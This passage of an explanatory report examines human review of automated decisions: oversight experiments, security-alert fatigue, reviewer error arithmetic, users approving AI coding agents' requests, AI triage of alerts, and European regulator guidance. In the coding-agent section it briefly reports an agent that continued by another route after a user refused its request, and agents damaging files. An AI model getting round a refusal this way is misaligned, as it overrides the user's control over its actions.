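*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the largest of these. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

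About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, and the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, they did not follow either system very much. Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasised this finding, reporting that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Most of them would have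 earned significantly more by following either system throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The advice still changed the overall result. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one, which also disadvantaged Italian applicants. A recommendation can have little influence on any one choice and still shift hundreds of choices in the same direction. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are correcting a system's bias, because they may be overriding it in the wrong cases.

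The German and Italian professionals also preferred applicants of their own nationality, and the fair system did not remove this bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system to suit their preferences. Their data also show that these preferences influenced choices just as much without a system, so the software doesn't seem to have made the bias worse.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, a problem the passport officers also had.

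For account reviews, this study is probably a better guide than the experiments with faces, because its participants weighed written facts about a person, as a bank's fraud team does. But nobody in the experiment lost a real job or loan, and choosing between two applicants is different from confirming an accusation. A similar test with log-ins or suspicious payments would be a better guide.

Other research finds that people follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in which public servants who deal directly with citizens trusted an AI recommendation if it confirmed their own professional judgement. At a checkpoint, this could make review least effective for the people who need it most, those the reviewer already suspects. A store manager who suspects a customer will take a false alert as proof, but will dismiss the same alert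 about a trusted regular as a mistake.

### When a weak reviewer makes things worse

Distrust has a cost when the system is usually right. Let *P* be the precision of the alerts, *C* the reviewer's catch rate and *M* the share of correct alerts that the reviewer wrongly rejects. As before, *W* is the harm of shutting out the wrong person and *L* the harm of letting in someone the organisation should have stopped. Compared with acting on every alert, review reduces the expected harm if

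(1 − *P*) × *C* × *W* > *P* × *M* × *L*.

Howard's volunteers had a *C* of 75% and an *M* of 28% when they saw the label "same person". If reviewers like them checked 100 alerts, of which 90 were correct, they would catch seven or eight of the ten false alerts but also reject about 25 correct ones, raising the total number of errors from 10 to about 28. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, these reviewers are useful only when precision is below about 73%. If wrongly removing a shopper is four times as bad as missing a banned one, they are useful up to a precision of about 91%.

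These thresholds are only illustrations because the researchers deliberately chose difficult faces. In practice, reviewers would probably recognise more of the correct matches, and they could do better still with information that the software lacks.

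## What does a high volume of alerts do to review?

Suppose an online service handles a million log-ins a day, ten of which come from stolen accounts. Its detector flags 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The *precision* of the alerts, meaning the share that are correct, is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours of work a day.

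Precision is so low because theft is so rare. Let *b* be the share of log-ins that are thefts, *s* the share of thefts that the detector flags, and *f* the share of legitimate log-ins that it flags. Then

precision = *b* × *s* / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

With *b* at 1 in 100,000, precision depends almost entirely on *f*. Cutting false alerts tenfold would raise precision far more than flagging all ten thefts, which would raise it only to 1.0%.

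| Per day | Original detector | Ten times fewer false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Review time | 84 hours | 9 hours |
| Owners locked out if reviewers catch 95% of false alerts | 50 | 5 |

The shorter queue needs one or two reviewers instead of about a dozen, but eleven out of twelve alerts are still false. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about nine legitimate log-ins in a million.

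The last row assumes better reviewers than the passport officers in Sydney, who caught 86% of impostors. With the original detector, even these reviewers would lock out 50 rightful owners a day to stop at most nine thieves. They would also have to stay equally careful through 84 hours of mostly false alerts.

### Alert fatigue in security teams

Most research on long alert queues comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Their alerts are mostly about devices and network traffic, not customers. But a SOC analyst, like someone who reviews log-ins, has to decide whether something unusual is also harmful.

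In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the number of alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. Its network monitoring software produced 115.6 million alerts from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. At five minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours to review, so the team could not have examined every one. From 2020, a router handled some alerts automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks.

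Many of the others were not mistakes by the software. At least 27% concerned real attacks that failed. Another 49% were *benign triggers*, where the software correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The customer's log-in from Lisbon on a new phone is also a benign trigger, because it is unusual but blocking it would be wrong.

Analysts had described the same pattern earlier. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The interviewees attributed most of these false positives to benign triggers, which are alerts set off by activity that has a legitimate explanation. This may be why analysts in an earlier interview study did not consider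 false positives a major problem, which surprised the researchers. Benign triggers still take time, because someone has to find the explanation.

Alahmadi and colleagues warn that this tedious checking can wear analysts out until they stop responding to alerts. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards closing them quickly. The best-known failure is the 2013 theft of credit card data from Target, a US retailer. Its new security tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malware automatically. Earlier false alerts may have made the staff sceptical, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

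Analysts can also get through the queue without examining each alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways: using rules to suppress a whole class of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the tool's own severity score. A suppression rule can close thousands of alerts at once. For example, a service that closed every log-in alert from a popular VPN would spare many travellers a check but also let in any thief who used that VPN.

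### Survey claims and measured effects

Surveys disagree about how many alerts go unexamined. Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 security professionals and found that 63% of alerts remain unaddressed, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that a survey for Crogl put the share above half. Prophet Security's 2026 figure was nearly a third, judging by the headline of Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*. The company had reported 40% a year earlier, according to Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025).

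All three companies sell AI products to security teams, so they benefit if the backlog looks large. The answers are also estimates by staff, who may not agree on what counts as an alert or an investigation. If a rule closes an alert in a second, staff at one company could count it as handled and staff at another as ignored. The surveys are decent evidence that many teams leave alerts unexamined, but not of how many, and the drop from 40% to under a third doesn't prove an improvement.

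Some figures are also repeated with a citation to a source that doesn't contain them. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper from the security training institute SANS, states that two thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It credits both figures to the institute's 2025 survey, but the published report on that survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), contains neither. Another calculation in the paper is easy to check. At ten minutes each, 4,500 alerts a day take 750 hours, which would require 94 analysts working eight hours without a break.

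*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether false alerts make reviewers worse. It used alerts much like the Lisbon one, in which a user had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the log-ins. Participants, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, each judged 50 alerts using a guide to typical travel times. The share of false alerts was 50% for one group and 86% for the other.

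| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real threats | 80% | 33% |
| All alerts judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% seems to come from the second group's higher share of false alerts, not from worse judgement. On average, the first group escalated 78% of real threats and, as its overall accuracy implies, about 28% of false alerts. Applied to the second group's 7 real and 43 false alerts, these rates give about 5 correct escalations and 12 wrong ones, a precision of 31%. The second group therefore seems to have judged individual alerts about as well as the first, but it needed 40% more time, a measured effect of false alerts.

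However, the task took less than an hour, and fatigue may take weeks to develop. In older experiments that the paper reviews, people who learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. If an alarm came with too little information to check it, they tended to follow every alarm or ignore them all.

Analysts can also reach the right answer without knowing why it is right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve analysts six cases from their own SOC in Europe. The analysts correctly separated real from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. More experienced or confident analysts did not explain their decisions more accurately. The percentages are rough because the study covered only twelve people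 at one SOC. The gap may arise because analysts learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless. Relying on that knowledge saves time, but it fails when an attack looks like one of those alerts.

### When the important case is rare

People can also miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

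Trained professionals show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

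People miss rare threats largely because their criterion shifts, as in the Maryland experiment with labelled faces. After seeing hundreds of harmless bags, they need stronger evidence to judge the next one dangerous. In the airport study, a block of frequent threats with feedback improved detection even after threats became rare again, so the problem was not only poor eyesight or training.

The experiment with log-in alerts found no significant drop in detection, but one alert in seven was a real threat. According to the paper, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) did find a drop when only 1% of emails were malicious. The log-in queue at the start of this section has a similar rate, with 0.9% of alerts correct.

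The precision of the alerts determines whom the effect harms. When almost every alert is false, thieves are rare among the flagged customers, and reviewers may clear them by mistake. If a bank improves its detector until 95% of alerts are correct, innocent customers become the rare case. Reviewers who have confirmed nineteen thefts in a row may then need unusually strong evidence to believe that the twentieth customer is innocent. A better detector flags fewer innocent customers, but each one it flags could find it harder to be cleared.

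### Managers who recertify permissions

Many organisations periodically ask managers to confirm that their staff still need their access to systems. This process, called *recertification*, is meant to catch permissions that people kept after changing jobs or should never have had.

A manager reviewing 12 employees who each hold 60 permissions has 720 lines to check, which takes six hours at thirty seconds a line. Many of those lines are technical names that don't reveal what the permission allows. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who deal with such reviews, and they described problems with scale, technical complexity, frequent repetition and human error. The researchers concluded that a reviewer needs to know the employee's job and the permission's history as well as its name.

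Managers also have more reason to approve permissions than to remove them. If a manager removes a permission that an employee needs, the employee complains the next morning. If the manager leaves an unnecessary permission in place, usually nothing happens until an attacker takes over the account or the employee misuses the permission. A button that approves the whole list makes it even easier to skip the review.

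Companies rarely publish how often managers approve permissions, and the rate would be hard to interpret anyway. If 98% of permissions are still necessary, a careful manager approves 98%, while one who clicks "approve all" approves 100%. The two-point difference is easy to overlook, even though the second manager has missed every permission that should have been removed.

### Users who approve an AI agent's requests

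Much better figures exist for AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before they run a command, edit a file or contact another system, so the user acts as a reviewer, often dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the agent, suggests that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone can't prove that, because most requests may be harmless, just as most permissions may still be necessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and doesn't necessarily mean that users trust the agent more.

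Anthropic also measured the catch rate, which is more informative. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

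This is strong evidence, with some reservations, that people stop reading requests. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working with their own files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would approve most of them.

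Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so it is easier to judge than a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of approval designs, describes approving a plan instead of each step as one way to reduce fatigue. But the two rates don't measure the same thing. People may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they have spotted a danger.

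Requests to approve individual commands often lack the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not made the effect clear. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

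Reviewers' standards can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

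An approval rate of 37% is far below 97%, but the upward trend could still be a sign of declining scrutiny. It could also mean that the agents improved, since all of them received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because approval of human-written code did not rise in the same projects. But that comparison doesn't rule out better AI code, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count the defects that reviewers let through.

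### Reducing the queue

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. Whether it is worth the extra missed thefts depends on how many alerts the team can review. Suppose the log-in team has 20 hours a day for review, enough for 240 alerts. If it picks 240 of the original 1,009 at random, it will see about two of the nine thefts. Now suppose a higher threshold leaves 100 false alerts and 6 correct ones. The team can review all 106 and see six thefts, although the other three no longer trigger an alert. Reviewing the highest scores first has much the same effect.

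If review capacity were unlimited, the threshold would depend on the costs of the two errors. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use the same kind of formula as the blocking rule in the first section, *W* / (*W* + *L*), but replace *W* with the cost of a needless investigation. If missing an attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, analysts should investigate any alert with at least a 9.1% probability of being an attack. For log-ins the ratio is far higher, because a review takes five minutes and a theft can empty an account. Following the formula would then create a queue that no team could finish. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their approach in a simulation without analysts, so their results don't show how people cope with such a queue.

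Better detection rules can avoid some of this trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause much more work if they repeat the same alert without limit or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A SOC that applied the paper's design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage. For log-ins, a rule could check the staff travel record before raising an alert. This would remove some false alerts without raising the threshold for thieves.

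Grouping related alerts helps when one event causes many of them. In one attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single compromised server set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of one kind. If these are grouped into one case, an analyst has one decision to make. Roelofs (2024) describes a model that combines weak signals from many alerts at a company with over 50,000 employees. The model detected all 592 known attacks with two false positives. However, this result comes from one company, and the 592 attacks don't include any that the company never discovered.

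Grouping alerts works less well for access decisions. If a thousand travellers log in from new phones, the alerts concern separate people and there may be nothing to group. If a thief tries 200 accounts from one network address, treating the attempts as one case makes the pattern easier to see. But a reviewer who blocks the whole group may also lock out a customer who used the same VPN. Reviewers can investigate the accounts together, but they still need to decide on each one separately.

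### When AI closes alerts before anyone sees them

Security companies increasingly offer AI that investigates each alert and closes the ones it considers harmless. SANS (2026) found that 79% of the SOCs it surveyed used AI in some form, though only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. Expert Insights reports that in Prophet Security's survey, 72% of teams that used AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. That figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many real attacks the AI closed as harmless.

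Most tests of accuracy use conditions very unlike those in a real SOC. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), language models planned searches through log files, summarised the evidence and gave a verdict. They were much more accurate with this procedure than without it, but the test used one hypothetical alert and two half-hour periods from a public dataset, one with an attack and one without. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset had tested a system in production.

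The coding agents provide a more direct comparison between a person and an automated check. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed, so asking for a person's approval as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers had little information and a long series of requests, so the result doesn't apply to a reviewer who can phone the customer.

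The effect on access decisions depends on whether the AI can only close alerts or can also confirm them. If it can only close them, and a person must still confirm every block, nobody loses an account without human review. However, no person checks for thieves whom the AI mistakes for customers. If the AI can also confirm alerts, it can trigger blocks without human review, so blocking becomes automatic after an additional AI check.

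Suppose the AI closes 95% of the false log-in alerts and wrongly closes 10% of the correct ones. Reviewers then receive about 58 alerts a day instead of 1,009. Precision rises to 14%, and review takes less than five hours. About one theft a day, or roughly 330 a year, goes undetected because the AI closed the alert. This may well still be an improvement, because the original team could never finish its queue. A team with 20 hours saw only two of the nine thefts, and now it would see about eight.

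The AI's mistakes are hard to find, however, because reviewers no longer see the closed alerts. The service may learn of a wrongly closed alert only when a customer reports the theft. If the service also trains its detector on the AI's decisions, the detector learns to treat those thefts as normal. Reviewers also see fewer ordinary log-ins, so they may develop a form of automation bias and assume that any alert the AI leaves open is a theft.

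Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose two safeguards for a similar system on submarines: keep every case the AI handles, and regularly make people review some of them. They have not tested the system. The proposal is sensible, but random checks find rare mistakes slowly. In the log-in example, the AI closes about 950 alerts a day, of which one is a theft. A reviewer who spends eight hours a day checking 100 of them would find a wrongly closed theft about once every ten days.

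## How should a checkpoint be designed?

Three European regulators have published advice on designing human review. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on its draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final guidance in July. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a guideline on the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. In May 2026, the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves.

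None of this advice is binding, but it can have consequences. In August 2025 the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the country's tax authority, which had over 100 automated tools for selecting cases that need extra attention. The tax authority had reported human involvement for more than three quarters of them. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the regulator told it to find out whether that involvement was meaningful, and added that time pressure or an unclear system can be enough to make a decision count as solely automated.

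### What sends a case to a person

A threshold sends a case to review when the score is high, but it doesn't help when the score is meaningless, for instance because the account is a day old and has no history. The EDPS warns against assuming that software will refer the cases it handles badly to a person, since it may have no mechanism for doing so. In its example, a system that assesses welfare claims should alert a person when income records contradict the applicant's declaration. A log-in service can likewise alert a person when data is missing or conflicting.

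The Dutch draft gives two examples of what goes wrong without human review. A misplaced comma can make an amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer can resolve either case quickly.

The EDPS also advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Taken literally, this would rule out almost all detectors of rare events, because most of what they flag is harmless. It makes more sense to ask how many wrong decisions remain after review, and whether a better detector could have prevented them.

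### Who receives it

According to the Dutch draft, a reviewer should understand in outline how the algorithm reaches its results, and the organisation should ask whether the reviewer could make the decision without it. If nobody knows both the subject and the software, a subject specialist can work with a colleague who knows the software. Training should include cases where the system failed. The EDPS cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. For face matching, the studies of passport officers support choosing reviewers by test results rather than experience.

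In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the draft, respondents warned of reviewers who follow the algorithm for one group of people and trust their own judgement for another. Someone who already suspects a customer is therefore a poor choice to review an alert about that customer. Assigning alerts at random within a qualified team avoids this with almost no extra effort. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that the review doesn't need. Its reason is data protection, but hiding a customer's nationality also prevents it from influencing the reviewer.

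If the team cannot finish its queue, its order determines who gets reviewed. The Dutch draft points out that sorting by place name could expose people in Amsterdam to more investigation than people in Zoetermeer. A log-in team should sort by possible harm and by how long the customer has been waiting.

### What the reviewer sees first

A reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" starts from that conclusion, and a red score has a similar implication. The Dutch regulator therefore prefers neutral scores. It cites research by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score. This supports caution with scores, but the research didn't test colour. The EDPS also warns that colours can lead to hasty acceptance, but offers no experiment comparing red and grey scores. Neutral colours are still preferable to red despite the weak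 evidence, because using them has no downside.

A stronger measure is *prior judgement*, where reviewers see the facts and record an answer before they see the software's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task, but they found the AI's advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

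Prior judgement made these radiologists more independent but no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Whether that helps depends on the precision of the alerts. If most alerts are false, a reviewer who agrees less often will clear more innocent customers, but if 95% are correct, most of the alerts the same reviewer rejects will be correct.

Other prompts to think also reduce acceptance. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the prompts were more helpful to people who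 enjoy demanding thinking. A team that dislikes a prompt may find ways around it, such as entering the same provisional answer every time.

None of the three regulators recommends prior judgement for every case. The Dutch draft describes it as an occasional test of whether reviewers exercise their own judgement, and the EDPS mentions it for tasks that are not urgent. Even if the score is hidden, reviewers at a checkpoint still know there was an alert. The Dutch regulator suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every case has a problem. This makes sense when most alerts are correct, but it adds less when nearly all are false, because most people in the queue are already innocent.

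Explanations are a less reliable remedy. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research it cites found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple, while some found that they can increase it. Checkable facts, such as "first log-in from this phone", probably help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph on why the log-in is suspicious.

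The EDPS wants outputs displayed with a confidence score, while the Dutch draft warns that a bare 0.5 means little and that whatever reviewers see first anchors their judgment. A checkpoint can meet both concerns by showing the score late and in a form reviewers can interpret, such as "of 100 log-ins with this score, about 6 were thefts". The screen should also list what nobody has checked yet because, as respondents to the Dutch consultation noted, people concentrate on the information in front of them and overlook what is missing.

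### Facts from outside the system

Even with a neutral screen, the reviewer has only the data the software had. The Dutch draft therefore asks organisations whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm or can get it. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day.

The affected person is often the best source of information. But the regulator warns that asking them for it can be a burden, so training should cover when asking is useful and what the alternatives are. For log-ins, a travel record may make it unnecessary to call the customer. If the reviewer does contact the customer, they should use a phone number registered well before the log-in, because a thief may control the email account.

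Suppose a team has 106 alerts, of which 6 are thefts, and sends each customer a message. Suppose 90% of the rightful owners reply and convincingly confirm the log-in, and 5% of thieves do too. Only about one in 300 of those who confirm is a thief, so a convincing reply is strong evidence that the log-in is legitimate. Those who don't confirm include 5.7 thieves and 10 owners on average, so about 36% are thieves. A rule that blocks everyone who doesn't confirm would therefore block more owners than thieves, and many of those owners are perhaps asleep or on a plane.

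These rates are invented, and the regulators cite no trial that measures how much decisions improve with contact. The argument for contact relies on cases such as Uber's, where contact with the driver was the best evidence of a real review.

### What the reviewer may decide

Some systems offer the reviewer only yes or no. The Dutch draft warns that this can rule out a tailored solution that was possible before the algorithm was introduced. In the Spanish guideline's examples, a doctor can adjust the insulin dose that the software proposes, and an official can change the amount of a family's aid. A log-in reviewer likewise needs an option between leaving the account open and blocking it, such as asking the customer to prove their identity.

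The reviewer also needs a way to correct the record. In another Dutch example, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the link. Rite Aid's employees could report a bad match but could not stop the photo from producing more alerts.

Written reasons are meant to prevent reflexive decisions. It is better to require a reason of the same length whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the system's output, and to require that it mention at least one fact other than the score. Agreeing becomes the quicker option if reasons are required only for rejections, which the EDPS mentions as a possibility and many organisations would naturally choose. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took, which allows them to be compared later.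 None of the guidance cites an experiment on whether writing reasons improves a review. The security analysts usually judged alarms correctly but often couldn't name the cause, so a poor explanation may accompany a good decision.

Letting reviewers overrule a signal does little good if they are afraid to do it. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, and its advisers could change the result. According to the Dutch draft, their handbook stated that the system recorded every correction, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Advisers rarely made corrections. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

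To address this problem, the EDPS wants the task description to give operators the power to override the system, and wants them to be able to halt it entirely without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. The Dutch regulator wants organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for a mistake. Yet both also recommend monitoring how often reviewers override the system, which is close to what frightened the Polish advisers. An organisation can reduce that fear by examining confirmed alerts as often as rejected ones, so that reviewers have to answer for locking out innocent customers as well as for letting in thieves.

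Pressure can also come from targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many passed them on without a proper review because management measured volume. Protecting dissenters would not have helped much there, since staff had no time to find problems they could object to.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

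For serious decisions, such as withdrawing someone's funds, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently. Additional reviewers are worthwhile only if they reach their judgments independently.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false alerts. If two reviewers judge independently and both must confirm, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of false alerts get through. Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and simply follows it half the time. The first still approves 20% of false alerts. The second then approves half of those automatically and 20% of the other half, so 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%, get through. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *k* the share of cases in which the second reviewer just follows, the share that passes both is

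*e* × [*k* + (1 − *k*) × *e*].

At *k* = 1 the result is 20%, and the organisation is paying two people for the work of one.

Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer is therefore the most valuable part of the design, and there is decent evidence for it. The volunteers in Maryland followed a label from another person about as readily as one from a computer. But no experiment in the regulators' guidance compares second reviewers at a checkpoint who can see the first answer with those who can't.

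The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel review, where both judge without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review doubles the work. Passing on only the alerts that the first reviewer confirmed, without showing that answer, reduces the work, but the second reviewer will soon work out that every case in the queue has already been confirmed. Mixing in an equal number of cases that the first reviewer cleared makes the second reviewer less sure of the first one's answer.

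Requiring two confirmations also lets more thieves go. If each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of real thefts, two reviewers together clear 19%. The EDPS wants a documented tie-breaker for disagreements, and a third independent reviewer would cut that figure to 2.8%. However, the third reviewer would also confirm some false alerts on which the first two disagreed, raising the share of false alerts confirmed from 4% to 10.4%. An organisation should decide which error matters more to it before choosing how to break a tie. It may not need a third person if a disagreement can lead to a milder measure.

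### Time, workload and rotation

A reviewer with too many alerts will skim them, however the screen is designed. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions. The Dutch regulator says that no single time per case suits every decision and warns against daily minimums, but neither body gives a number. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that attention can drop sharply within a day's work, but their results don't give a safe limit for other tasks.

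Queueing theory offers another reason for a limit. For a single reviewer, with alerts arriving at random and reviews varying in length, the average wait is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × the average review time,

where *ρ* is the share of working time spent on reviews. With five-minute reviews, the average wait is 20 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes at 95%. Several reviewers who share a queue do better, but waits still rise steeply as the spare time disappears. A manager who sees idle reviewers as waste will produce exactly the delays that tempt an organisation to block first.

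Rotation has two purposes. The EDPS recommends moving operators between tasks to prevent habituation. Its earlier paper describes a proposal by Laux to limit the terms of people such as auditors, so that they don't become too close to the organisation they oversee. The guidance doesn't cite a trial of either kind of rotation. Rotation could reduce expertise somewhat. Trying it and comparing error rates is reasonable, but it shouldn't be a substitute for shortening the queue.

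### If nobody answers

None of the Dutch draft, the Spanish guideline and the EDPS checklist has a rule for an alert that nobody reviews in time. Every checkpoint has such a rule in practice, because the software will do something when the deadline passes.

Suppose ten of the 106 alerts go unanswered one night. On average, about nine of them concern rightful owners. If the software blocks all ten, those owners lose access without any review. Blocking by default also rewards understaffing, because the organisation saves money on every review it doesn't carry out. If the software lets all ten through, a theft succeeds on roughly half of such nights. Thieves could also exploit this default by triggering hundreds of false alerts to hide a real one.

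A better rule sends an unanswered alert to an on-call reviewer partway to the deadline. If that reviewer doesn't answer either, the software imposes a measure that the customer can clear alone, such as an identity check, and keeps the alert open. An unanswered alert should never lead to the lasting block. The length and conditions of any temporary restriction depend on whether cutting access before review is justified at all. The organisation should also investigate each missed deadline as a fault. In the EDPS's view, when an operator misses an alert, the useful question is why the burden of alerts became unmanageable.

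No regulator cites evidence on time-out rules, so this rule is based on the arithmetic and the aim of prior review. It would be worth testing, because an identity check that many owners fail would in effect block them.

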